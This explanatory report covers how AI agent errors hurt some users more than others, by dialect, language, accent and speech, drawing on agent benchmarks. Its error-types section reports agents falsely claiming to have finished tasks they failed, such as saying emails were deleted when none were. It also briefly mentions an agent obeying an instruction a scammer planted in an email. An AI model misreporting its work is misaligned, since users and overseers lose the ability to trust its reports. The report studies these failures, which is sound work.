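# How the harm from AI agent errors is distributed across users

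## What an agent error is and how its harm can be uneven

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling other software or operating a screen. For example, a chatbot can explain how to change the delivery address on an order, while an agent can make the change in the shop's system. If the agent gets the address wrong, the parcel goes astray, and the harm depends largely on who was waiting for it. Agents' mistakes and the resulting losses may affect some people more than others, such as speakers of other languages and dialects, disabled people, people with unusual records, and people with little money.

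Definitions of an agent differ mostly in how much independence they require. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the term for systems that plan and pursue complex goals with significant autonomy. A simple agent that handles returns for a shop might not meet that definition but could still lose somebody's refund, so a looser definition suits the study of errors better. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) describe the user as delegating, or transferring authority to execute a task. They point out that delegation always gives the agent some discretion, because people phrase their requests loosely and leave the agent to decide the rest. An agent can therefore complete a task without doing what the user meant.

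Personal AI agents became widely used in the autumn of 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) described a product that books, buys and negotiates on the user's behalf. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Account numbers overstate use, however. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that, a few weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 2 December OpenAI lowered the entry price for Dots from $100 to $20 a month and brought them to the UK, Switzerland and the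 European Economic Area.

These systems still fail often. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks based on real requests, each set among messy files that partly contradict one another. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at least once in three tries on 75.1% of the tasks, but all three times on only 48.8%. Koc adds that some of the variation may come from the automated judge.

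### One address change, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in an invented online shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agent works as the shop's assistant, and a second language model, called a simulated user, plays the customer. The 2024 scores are out of date, but the shop's rulebook still shows clearly what the job involves.

Suppose a customer will be staying with her sister and wants one order, a lamp, sent there. She gives the agent the order number and her sister's address. The agent must first confirm who she is by finding her account by email address, or by name and zip code, even if she has already given her user ID. It does this with a tool call, which is a single instruction to other software, and the software returns either an account or an error. The agent then makes a second tool call to fetch the order, because it may change the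 address only while the order's status is "pending". Before making the change, it must describe the change to her and wait for an explicit yes.

The agent now writes to the database for the first time, and two of its tools could plausibly do the job. One changes the address on a single pending order, and the other changes the default address on the customer's account. After calling one of them, the agent tells the customer that the new address is in place. She can see the agent's messages but not its exchanges with the database, so she has only this report to rely on until the parcel arrives or fails to arrive.

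Yao and colleagues grade each attempt by comparing the final database with the one state that the request should have produced, and by checking that the agent's replies contain any facts the customer asked for. The success rate is the share of attempted tasks that end in the state the user asked for, and the failure rate is the share that do not. They concede that a pass does not guarantee good conduct, because an agent that makes the right change without getting the customer's explicit yes also passes.

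### Four kinds of error

The agent can take a wrong action, such as typing flat 12 instead of flat 21, or changing the default address instead of the address on the lamp order. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs of GPT-4o, the best model in their test. They attributed 55% of the failures to wrong details in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer, and another 25% to a wrong decision about what to do.

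The agent can also leave out part of a request, which is an omission. Suppose the customer has two pending orders and wants both sent to her sister, but the agent changes only one. Partly resolved requests made up the remaining 19% of those failures. In one run, the customer wanted wrong addresses corrected in all her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

An agent can also do more than it was asked. Suppose it changes the lamp's delivery address as requested but also overwrites the customer's default address, so her later orders keep going to her sister's after she has gone home. The lamp arrives and the task looks finished, but the problem shows up weeks later. Mittal and colleagues sorted complaints from a corpus of 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 kinds of failure and found users reporting agents that overstepped their authority.

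*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) counted these errors on 18 of the shop's tasks. With a simulated user, the agent performed the right action with wrong details in 32.2% of tasks, missed a required action in 17.8% and added an extra one in 5.6%. One task can contain several errors. The agent was GPT-4o again, so the rates are out of date and their ranking may be too. The agent's replies also had missing or incorrect information in 31.4% of tasks, which is hard to classify as an action error. Such errors matter most when they affect which action is taken, as when a customer cancels an order because the agent quoted the wrong price.

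The fourth kind is the false completion report, in which the agent says it has done something it has not done. For example, the call to the database fails, nothing changes, and the agent tells the customer that the lamp is on its way to her sister. *HINTBench* (2026), a test of agent faults, includes a similar case in which the agent tells the user it has submitted an order that is still a draft. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro that used up its query quota during an email clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that all the eligible threads were gone.

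Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success after failing, using 9,876 runs by eight families of models on the successor to Yao and colleagues' test. In the retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 47% of the failed runs and admitted failure in 28%; the rest were ambiguous. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, the agent claimed success in only 3% of the failed runs. This suggests that letting customers check for themselves strongly protects against false claims, although Advani wants more settings like the telecom one before drawing a causal conclusion. Developers have started to track the problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its published reports on its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI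 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work.

The failure rate defined above counts all failures, including those the customer caused. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations between the agent and real people and traced 62.2% of the failures to the user, 24.5% to the agent and 11.1% to both. The user-side failures reflect ambiguity, misunderstanding and instructions that people followed only in part. Including them seems right for studying unequal harm, because if agents cope worse with how some people phrase their requests, counting only the agent's own errors would hide that difference. This overcounts somewhat, since it includes failures no agent could prevent, such as when a customer gives the wrong street.

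### From failure to harm

An agent can fail a task without harming anyone. In one ShellBench task, the agent had to recommend a restaurant for a group dinner. By Koc's count, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because the answer did not name the source files for the group's budget or timing. Those 331 answers would still have sent the group to the right restaurant. An agent that sends a refund to a closed account also fails one task, but that failure leaves the customer without their money.

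Between the failure and the loss stands the question of whether the user notices. An uncaught error is one that the user does not notice in time to prevent or reverse its effect. A customer who spots the wrong flat number in the confirmation email can have it corrected before the van leaves, and one who never opens the email can't. Putting these pieces together gives a simple measure for a group of users over a year:

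expected harm = tasks delegated × failure rate × share of errors uncaught × average loss from an uncaught error

Here is how it works for two groups, with invented figures.

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated per year | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Failure rate | 4% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Share of errors uncaught | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Average loss from an uncaught error | $40 | $80 | 2 |
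| Expected harm per year | $40 | $240 | 6 |

A member of group A has four failures a year, misses one of them and loses $40. A member of group B has six, misses three and loses $80 on each of those three, or $240 in total. The failure ratio, one group's failure rate divided by the other's, is only 1.5, and the failure gap is two percentage points, which many readers of a benchmark table would overlook. The harm to group B is six times as large because its members also miss twice the share of their failures and lose twice as much on each one they miss. If the developer then cut group B's failure rate to 4%, a test of success rates would show equality, but a member of group B would still lose $160 a year, compared with $40 for a member of group A.

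The last factor is the average loss from *uncaught* errors, which can differ a lot from the average over all errors. In a survey of 73 experienced users by Mittal and colleagues, the failures that people rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. These are perceptions, not measured losses, but if the pattern holds, the errors that users miss tend to be the more costly ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90 errors cost $10 each and 10 cost $500 each, an average of $59. Users catch 60% of the $10 errors but only 20% of the $500 errors. That leaves 44 uncaught errors with a total loss of $4,360, or about $99 each. Multiplying 44 by the overall average of $59 would give only $2,596, missing about two-fifths of the harm.

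The formula also sets the cost of a caught error at zero, which is too low because supervision takes time. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who supervises most of the agent's actions and finds that this takes several times longer than doing the work alone. The formula also adds up dollars without accounting for the fact that $80 matters more to some people than to others.

### Neighbouring problems, and a hard case

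The best-known way automated systems treat groups unequally is by making biased decisions about people. If a lender's model scores one group's loan applications too low, it has produced a score, as its operator asked, but the score is unfair. Showing that bias requires some idea of what a fair score would have been. An agent error can be judged by a simpler standard, which is whether the user got what they asked for.

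Lack of access is a separate problem. Sharp and colleagues distinguish whether people have an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run. Someone without an agent delegates no tasks, so the formula gives an expected harm of zero, however much that person loses by doing without. A low figure therefore doesn't show that a group is well served. The two problems can overlap, since people who pay less may get weaker agents that fail more often. Equal access would not by itself make the errors equal, because Sharp and colleagues also observe that identical agents can perform very differently for users with different digital literacy and hardware.

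Deliberate misuse differs from agent error in intent. When a fraudster uses an agent to steal from other people's bank accounts, the agent succeeds at the task its user gave it. Some cases involve both misuse and error. If a scammer plants an instruction in an email and the victim's own agent obeys it, the scammer has misused the system, but the agent has also failed its user. The harm from that failure can be uneven across users, as it can with any other agent error.

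An agent's error is harder to classify when it harms someone other than the person who delegated the task. Suppose an employer tells an agent to gather job applicants' documents and invite everyone with a complete file to an interview. The agent overlooks a certificate that one applicant sent as a second attachment, marks her file as incomplete and doesn't invite her. She neither chose the agent nor gave it instructions. Mittal and colleagues build their account around a delegating user who defines the task, grants the authority and bears the consequences. Here the employer defines the task and grants the authority, but the applicant bears the consequences.

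This case is an omission because the employer wanted every complete file and the agent left out the applicant's, which was complete. The outcome resembles that of a biased decision, since she loses her chance at the job. If the employer had asked for the ten most promising applicants and the agent had marked her down, the agent would not have departed from its instruction in this way, and the case would count as a biased decision. The distinction is less clear when an employer asks for "suitable" applicants, because it is hard to tell without checking the agent's tool calls whether the agent misread the file or misjudged the person.

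Once cases like hers count as agent errors, the formula has to cover tasks that concern a person as well as those she delegates. A high share of the errors in tasks that concern her but that someone else delegated probably goes uncaught. The employer does not know that an invitation is missing, so it has no reason to look for it, and the applicant cannot tell a lost attachment from an ordinary rejection. She also cannot switch to another agent or go back to handling the matter herself, as a dissatisfied user of Muse or Dots can.

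## Requests written in other languages and dialects

An agent learns what its user wants almost entirely from the words of the request, so failure rates could plausibly vary with its language. Older research on chatbots gave some reason to expect this. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models factual questions and included a short description of the person asking. The models tended to answer less accurately when the description mentioned weak English, little formal education or an origin outside the US. Those models are now well out of date, and a wrong answer is only one way an agent can fail. Researchers have since tested agents in several dialects of English and nearly 30 other languages.

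### Real speakers of two American dialects

The best evidence on dialect comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who replaced the simulated customer in the shop test with real people. They recruited about 40 participants for most groups, gave each person four of 18 retail tasks, and had them chat with an agent running on GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The study compared White Americans who said they mostly used Standard American English with Black Americans who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The instructions gave participants IDs such as "User b63" instead of names, so the agent had only their typed messages to go by.

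| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The failure rate was 49.4% for speakers of Standard American English and 60.6% for AAVE speakers, a ratio of 1.2. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. After adjustment, Standard American English speakers had about 1.8 times the odds of success of AAVE speakers overall, and about 3.5 times the odds among people aged 55 and over. The 18.7-point gap in that oldest group is rough because it included only 22 AAVE speakers.

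Young participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria succeeded in 46.2%, 43.5% and 43.7% of tasks, respectively. None of the differences between countries was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that there is no gap. With about 160 conversations per group, two groups would have to differ by roughly 11 points for the difference to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of five or six points.

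Most of the dialect gap came from tasks where the agent took the right action with wrong details, which happened in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. The agent missed a required action in 23.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 18.5% with Standard American English speakers, and the rates of other errors hardly differed. The two groups wrote messages of about the same length and used polite phrases about equally often, so curt or rude messages don't explain the gap.

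It is harder to say whether the agent misread the AAVE speakers or they gave it different details. Seshadri and colleagues read failed human conversations and attributed most of the failures to the user, but they did not break that count down by dialect. Race and dialect also coincide completely in this sample, so any unmeasured difference between the two groups could contribute to the gap. The researchers tested only one agent, and the gap may be much larger or smaller for the agents now on sale.

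### How far simulated users misestimate each group

Developers usually test agents with simulated users because real customers are slow and expensive to recruit. Seshadri and colleagues measured how wrong this makes the results for each group:

misestimate = Σᵢ wᵢ × |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|

The 18 tasks fall into six difficulty levels based on the agent's success rate over five runs with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. For each level i, the formula takes the absolute difference between the success rates with real people and with simulated users. It then averages the six differences, weighting each by wᵢ, the share of the human conversations at that level.

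For example, real Americans succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks at which the simulated customer never succeeded, a difference of 30.8 points. They succeeded in 39.0% of the tasks at which the simulated customer succeeded 60% of the time, a difference of 21.0 points. Across all six levels of simulated success, the difference averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average difference was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and AAVE speakers.

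The formula drops the sign, so it doesn't show whether the simulation is too optimistic or too pessimistic, but the average success rates do. With simulated users, the average across the 18 tasks is 50% by design. Speakers of Standard American English averaged 50.6%, so for them the errors at different levels nearly cancel out and the simulation's overall figure is about right. AAVE speakers averaged 39.4%, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated their success rate by more than 10 points.

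### Imitation dialects and newer agents

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) ran paired tests on newer agents, giving each agent the same task twice and changing only the wording of the request. A rule-based program rewrote each request using grammatical features of four varieties of English. A language model produced other versions that were, for example, indirect, formal or full of learners' mistakes. A second model checked that these versions kept the meaning of the original request.

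The main results are for GPT-5.6 Terra on three sets of tasks. EnronQA has 400 questions about a real email archive, ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which the agent must make a series of tool calls, and WorkBench has 90 email tasks in a simulated office. The table shows the change in success in percentage points. Asterisks mark changes that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
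|---|---|---|---|
| Original (success rate) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Learners' mistakes | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |

All four varieties reduced the system's accuracy on the email questions, but results were mixed in the tests that required actions. A small drop in accuracy can also mean a sizeable relative increase in failures. On EnronQA, Indian English raised the failure rate from about 7% to 11%, a ratio of 1.5. The gap on ToolTalk was much larger, but the ratio was only 1.3 because the agent already failed nearly half of those conversations in the original wording.

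The ToolTalk figures deserve some caution because shortening the request, one of the rewrites that Chen and colleagues expected to be harmless, lowered performance by 9.0 points. That is slightly more than the 8.7-point drop for Singapore English, which might therefore reflect sensitivity to any rewording.

The program also applied its dialect rules at the highest density that linguists have documented for each variety. Real speakers use some features in some sentences, and many people move towards standard English when they type to a company. A typical message should therefore contain fewer dialect features and cause fewer errors, which is why Chen and colleagues call this condition a deliberate worst case. It is a worst case mainly for grammar, though, because the rules probably miss much of what is distinctive in people's vocabulary and conversational habits. ToolTalk also rebuilds the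 conversation from a correct script before each turn, so one misunderstanding can't lead to another the way it can in a live chat.

GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.6 were also tested on EnronQA and ToolTalk. GPT-5.4-mini had significant losses in four of its eight dialect results, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Terra and none for Kimi K2.6. The affected dialects also differed between models, so a developer can't assume that a dialect that works with one model will work with another. For example, Black South African English made no difference to GPT-5.6 Terra's score on ToolTalk but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's by 18.0 points.

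### Indirect requests and missing actions

Indirect wording hurt performance more than any dialect on ToolTalk and WorkBench. An indirect request implies what the user wants without stating it, such as "Dana still doesn't seem to have the budget" instead of "Send Dana the budget." On ToolTalk, indirect wording lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate from about 52% to 30%, and the other two models' rates by 19.7 and 14.3 percentage points.

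The agents mostly failed by leaving out required actions. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that GPT-5.6 Terra made fell by 11.3 percentage points for indirect requests and 10.3 for formal ones, while the rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent made no tool call from 0.4% to 12.2% and lowered the rate of unwanted changes from 8.9% to 4.8%. An agent that does less makes fewer unwanted changes, so a developer who monitors only harmful actions could think the agent had improved.

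Chen and colleagues report this pattern for indirect and formal requests, but not for dialects. Applying it to dialects would be a mistake because the AAVE speakers in the shop test mostly encountered wrong details, with a smaller increase in omissions.

Chen and colleagues suggest that these styles do harm because they hide the main request. Indirect versions often drop the request's main verb, and formal versions often push it into a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could send Dana the budget." This can't be the whole explanation, because verbose versions on WorkBench displaced the main verb about as often as formal ones but lowered scores by only 1.9 points, compared with 12.2 for formal ones.

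The study did not measure who writes indirectly or formally, so it does not show whether agent errors affect some groups more than others. If older people or people from some cultures write this way more often, agents would fail at more of their tasks, even when their standard English is perfect.

### Instructions in eleven other languages

The best-known test of agents in languages other than English is *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025). It translates the instructions from four existing English test sets into 11 languages, including German, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Web pages, documents and code stay in English, as they would for a Korean speaker whose agent works with English-language software.

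The gap between English and other languages depended heavily on the kind of task. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files, the agent solved 47.4% of tasks in English and an average of 35.8% in the other languages. Its score outside English was 1.3 points lower on fixing software bugs and 0.1 points lower on mathematics. The agent also did worse outside English on the fourth set, which covers security.

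Hofman and colleagues attribute the difference to the share of natural language in the input. Mathematics problems consist largely of formulas and bug reports contain a lot of code, neither of which changes in translation, while GAIA tasks are nearly all prose. The test sets with more translated text did show larger losses, but four test sets are too few to establish a general relationship, and they also differed in agent and model. Neither the choice of agent nor the choice of model accounts for the pattern, however. The agent that lost 12 points on GAIA lost almost nothing on the mathematics problems, and when every agent ran on GPT-5-mini, the GAIA loss was still 10 points and the losses on code and mathematics were still below one point. GAIA tasks may still differ from mathematics problems in other ways that affect the loss.

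### How much of the gap is bad translation

An agent will also fail if the translated task makes no sense. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, rechecked the GAIA tasks from MAPS in five languages and found many such faults. One question asked for a three-letter country code, which was CUB, for Cuba. The Arabic answer key had the word for a lion cub instead, so an agent that gave the correct code would have been marked wrong.

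Human linguists corrected between 81% and 100% of the tasks, depending on the language, and three models then attempted both the uncorrected and corrected versions. On average over the five languages, the corrections cut the gap with English from 27.8 points to 8.4 for GPT-5.4, from 32.8 to 11.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 40.6 to 19.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. Errors in the test therefore caused between half and 70% of the apparent gap. All three models scored about 40% on the uncorrected versions, whatever their English score, so a model that was better in English looked more unequal for that reason alone.

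The gap reported in MAPS is thus probably too large. However, the linguists also adapted tasks to local life, for example by moving an American road trip to South Korea, so some of the gain in the corrected figures may come from easier tasks. The remaining gaps vary widely. GPT-5.4 scored 3.1 points lower in German than in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30.3 points lower in Arabic.

In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) translated a simulated phone, with its emails, calendar and other apps, into ten languages and tested seven agents on it. When a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, every agent scored lower outside English, by between 8.8 and 18.4 points. To separate the causes of this gap, the team had an AI system compare Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs in other languages with successful English runs of the same tasks and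 assign each failure a cause. The AI system attributed 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to translation and 10% to the automatic grader. Human reviewers checked a sample of these labels and agreed with 91% of them.

On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 did 14.0 points worse outside English. If the 55% is right, about eight of those points are real. The failure gap would then be smaller than the headline figures, but still about as large as the losses from the worst-case dialects.

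### Languages with little training text

Most of these languages have plenty of text for training models. Low-resource languages, which have little, show larger losses in some tests. For *LoWAgent*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites, including a railway ticket office and a government services portal, with identical versions in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Native speakers reviewed the translations, and people completed every task to confirm it was possible. The table gives the English success rate and the change in points for four of the eight models.

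| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |

GPT-6 Luna failed 16.4% of the tasks in English and 32.0% in Urdu, about twice as many. Seven of the eight models did worse in Urdu than in Hindi, which has a different script, even though speakers of the two languages can understand each other in everyday conversation. This suggests that the written form of a language, or the amount of text available in it, matters as well as the language itself.

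*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in the same direction in a broader test of stronger models. It ran five models on 699 tasks in 23 languages. Success rates were 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points lower in eight low-resource languages, such as Burmese, Khmer and Tamil, than in seven well-resourced ones. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 51.3% to 44.8%. Translation may explain some of the gap here too, because its rated quality also fell, from 4.28 to 3.91 out of 5. Human experts graded only the well-resourced languages, and an AI model graded the others.

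The agents in BabelArena also switched out of the user's language more often when that language was low-resource. In a sample of these switches, 91% were into English. Many were harmless remarks before a tool call, such as saying that the agent was about to check the weather. But a user who doesn't read English can't check an English message, and this is one way that higher failure rates in some languages could lead to more uncaught errors for their speakers.

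An agent's success also depends on which parts of the system are in the user's language. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapted the successor to the shop test to Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin, one layer at a time. Averaged over three models, success was 0.62 in English and 0.61 when only the conversation was in another language. When the shop's tools, rules and records were also in that language, success fell to 0.51, and to 0.45 in Thai. A Thai customer might therefore get better service from an agent at an English-language shop than at a Thai-language one.

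That one-point loss looks inconsistent with the much larger gap in MAPS, which also changed only the user's language. Faulty translation probably explains part of the difference. The form of the task may also matter, because an agent in a conversation can ask again if it misunderstands, while a GAIA agent receives its instruction only once. SEATauBench also used a language model to simulate the customers, and the model may write more standard Thai or Filipino than real customers do.

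### Misunderstanding, failed retrieval or a changed plan

These gaps could arise in at least three ways. The agent may misunderstand the request, understand it but fail to find the information it needs, or understand it and find the information but still go about the task differently. These causes need different remedies, since a better search tool won't help an agent that has misread the request.

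#### Misunderstanding

The evidence suggests that dialect wording causes errors mostly through misunderstanding. EnronQA records separately whether the search found the right email and whether the answer was correct. With GPT-5.6 Terra and the best search method, dialect wording lowered the share of correct answers by 3.0 percentage points, but lowered the share of searches that found the right email by only 0.9 points. So in most of the extra failures, the model probably had the right email and still answered wrongly.

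Linguists who inspected the agents' work for Caciolai and colleagues found that agents sometimes did too much when requests were in Chinese, Japanese or Indonesian, because those languages often leave out articles and plural markings. For example, "cancel the meeting" and "cancel the meetings" can look the same in Chinese, so an agent that guesses wrong can cancel every meeting when the user meant only one.

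One way to test this explanation is to translate the instructions first. When Hofman and colleagues translated every GAIA instruction back into English before the agent saw it, average success rose from 35.8% to 42%, recovering about half of the 11.6-point gap. Letting the agent decide whether and how to translate gave 40.9%. The result is consistent with misunderstanding but doesn't isolate it as the cause, since an agent given an English instruction will probably also search and plan in English. The unrecovered half doesn't show that there is a deeper problem either, because translating the question back can't fix a faulty answer key, such as the one with a lion cub as the answer.

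#### Failed retrieval

Verbose requests are the clearest case of failed retrieval. Chen and colleagues tried one search method that looks for emails that share words with the request. When the request contained a lot of chatter, the rate at which this method found the right email fell by 28 points, and accuracy fell by 26 points. With the best search method, which also weighs related terms, verbose wording hardly affected the search, and accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. This loss of accuracy therefore affects people who write at length, and a developer can remove most of it by changing the search software.

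Poor retrieval may also explain part of the loss in low-resource languages, at least in shopping. In BabelArena's shopping tasks, agents made 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tool calls in low-resource languages as in English, but the number hardly changed in another set of tasks covering food delivery and travel. Kuang and colleagues suspect that the product search works poorly with queries in those languages, so the agent keeps rephrasing them, though they did not test this directly.

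A related fault arises when the agent fills in a tool call. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that choose the right tool but write a value in the wrong language. For example, an agent might look up a customer's city under its English name in a database that holds only the local one. The call fails even though the agent understood the request. Chauhan and colleagues found that ordinary training on correct examples substantially reduces the problem. These errors may not be a large part of the gap, however, since openly language-related errors made up only 3% to 5% of the failures that Kuang and colleagues classified.

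When retrieval fails, the user may get no warning. In the EnronQA runs where the model never received the right email, it still answered confidently in 74% of cases and reported that the information was missing in 23%.

#### A changed plan

Hofman and colleagues checked whether plans changed in tasks that an agent solved in English but failed in every other language. Using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, they compared the agent's first planning step in each language with the English instruction. The English plan was the closer match in 85.7% of cases for the GAIA agent, but in only 25% for the bug-fixing agent, whose performance dropped little outside English.

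This evidence is weaker than it seems, because such software may score two English texts as more alike than an English text and a Hindi one even when the meaning is the same, and because the analysis covers only tasks that had already gone wrong outside English. The bug-fixing agent is a useful comparison, but its input is mostly English code, so its plans may have been in English throughout.

Records of what agents did are more convincing. Caciolai and colleagues compared runs of the same task across languages for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. Outside English, all three used a larger share of their tool calls to look things up and a smaller share to make changes, although the shift was only one to three percentage points. The extra failures came from making the wrong number of changes and from poor replies, while errors over quantities or categories did not become more common.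 On tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in English but failed in another language, it made an average of 11 fewer tool calls in the failed runs, which suggests that it stopped too early.

In an example from Monjur and colleagues, the agent searched for a product in an English shop, set the price filter and chose an item within the limit. In the Bengali version of the same shop, it searched for the right product but skipped the filter and chose an item outside the limit. The agent clearly understood which product the customer wanted, but we can't tell from its actions whether it overlooked the limit or merely left out the step. Many changed plans are ambiguous in the same way, because an agent that is unsure of an instruction will also act differently.

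Agents that fail at a task in another language can often do it, but less reliably. Claude Opus 4.7's gap was 14.0 points on a single attempt, 9.1 when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 when all three had to succeed. Lower reliability matters in practice because a customer who asks for a refund in Hindi usually gets one attempt.

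## Accents and atypical speech in voice agents

A voice agent takes spoken instructions, usually over the phone, so it has to recognise the words before it can act on them. If it recognises some people's speech less well, it can fail them more often even when they ask for the same thing in the same words. Tests of written dialect can't detect this difference.

### How sound becomes a tool call

Most voice agents use one of two designs. In a cascade, one model transcribes the caller's speech, a language model chooses what to do based on the transcript, and a third model speaks the reply. The language model receives only the transcript, so it can't detect that a word was unclear. A speech-to-speech agent uses a single model that makes tool calls and produces spoken replies directly from the caller's audio.

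Researchers usually measure transcription by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This rate is a poor guide to whether a voice agent will complete a task. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, point out that a confirmation code with one wrong character scores almost perfectly but is useless. They tested 12 voice agents on simulated calls to an airline and to two company help desks. Across the seven cascades, which transcribe speech into text before a language model processes it, accuracy on names, codes and dates had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion.

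Some misheard words lead to a wrong action. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants a package sent to fifteen Oak Street, but the assistant hears "fifty" and sends it to the wrong house. But if the agent mishears a name during an identity check, it can't open the account, so everything the customer called about fails.

### A failed identity check

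*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned the successor to the shop test into simulated phone calls. In one call, a customer named Mei Patel wants to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address. Before she has given any details, the agent searches for the account of "pat.doe@example.com", an email address she never mentioned, and finds nothing. It then asks her to spell her email address or give her name and zip code.

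She doesn't remember her email address, so she starts spelling her name. The agent interrupts after the first letter of her surname, and she has to give the other four letters separately. It combines the letters correctly, finds the account and moves on to the jigsaw. If it had heard "B" instead of "P", it would have searched for Mei Batel and found nobody, and it could not have exchanged the jigsaw or corrected the address.

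Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed calls and found that identity checks were the main bottleneck. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and some agents stopped responding after repeated failures. The agents' instructions already told them to ask for spelling, so reminding them would not have fixed the problem.

A bank has to check callers' identities more strictly than a shop does. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents on calls about bank cards, and the agents completed between 43% and 71% of the calls. The caller must give the last four digits of a card, a name, and an address or phone number. If the details don't match, the agent must not share any information or make any changes, and must refer the caller to another number. This rule makes sense because an impostor who learns which detail was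 wrong can try again. But a genuine caller whose surname was misheard is also referred elsewhere, without finding out which detail to spell again. The simulated callers had various accents, but the study did not isolate the effect of accent.

### Five voices and three providers

Ray and colleagues tested speech-to-speech agents from three providers on 278 tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice agents completed only 31% to 51% even with clear American voices, and 26% to 38% when the calls had accents, background noise and interruptions.

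To isolate the effect of accents, the researchers repeated the 114 retail tasks with different voices and no added noise or interruptions. The standard callers were two Americans. The other five voices represented people from Bangladesh, China, Senegal and India, and an American woman in her early 80s.

| Provider | Success, standard voices | Success, other voices | Failure gap in points | Failure ratio |
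|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 48% | 30% | 18 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% | 11 | 1.4 |
| Google | 45% | 44% | 1 | 1.0 |

The gap in failure rates is much larger for xAI's agent than for OpenAI's, but the ratio between the rates is about the same because OpenAI's agent failed less often to begin with.

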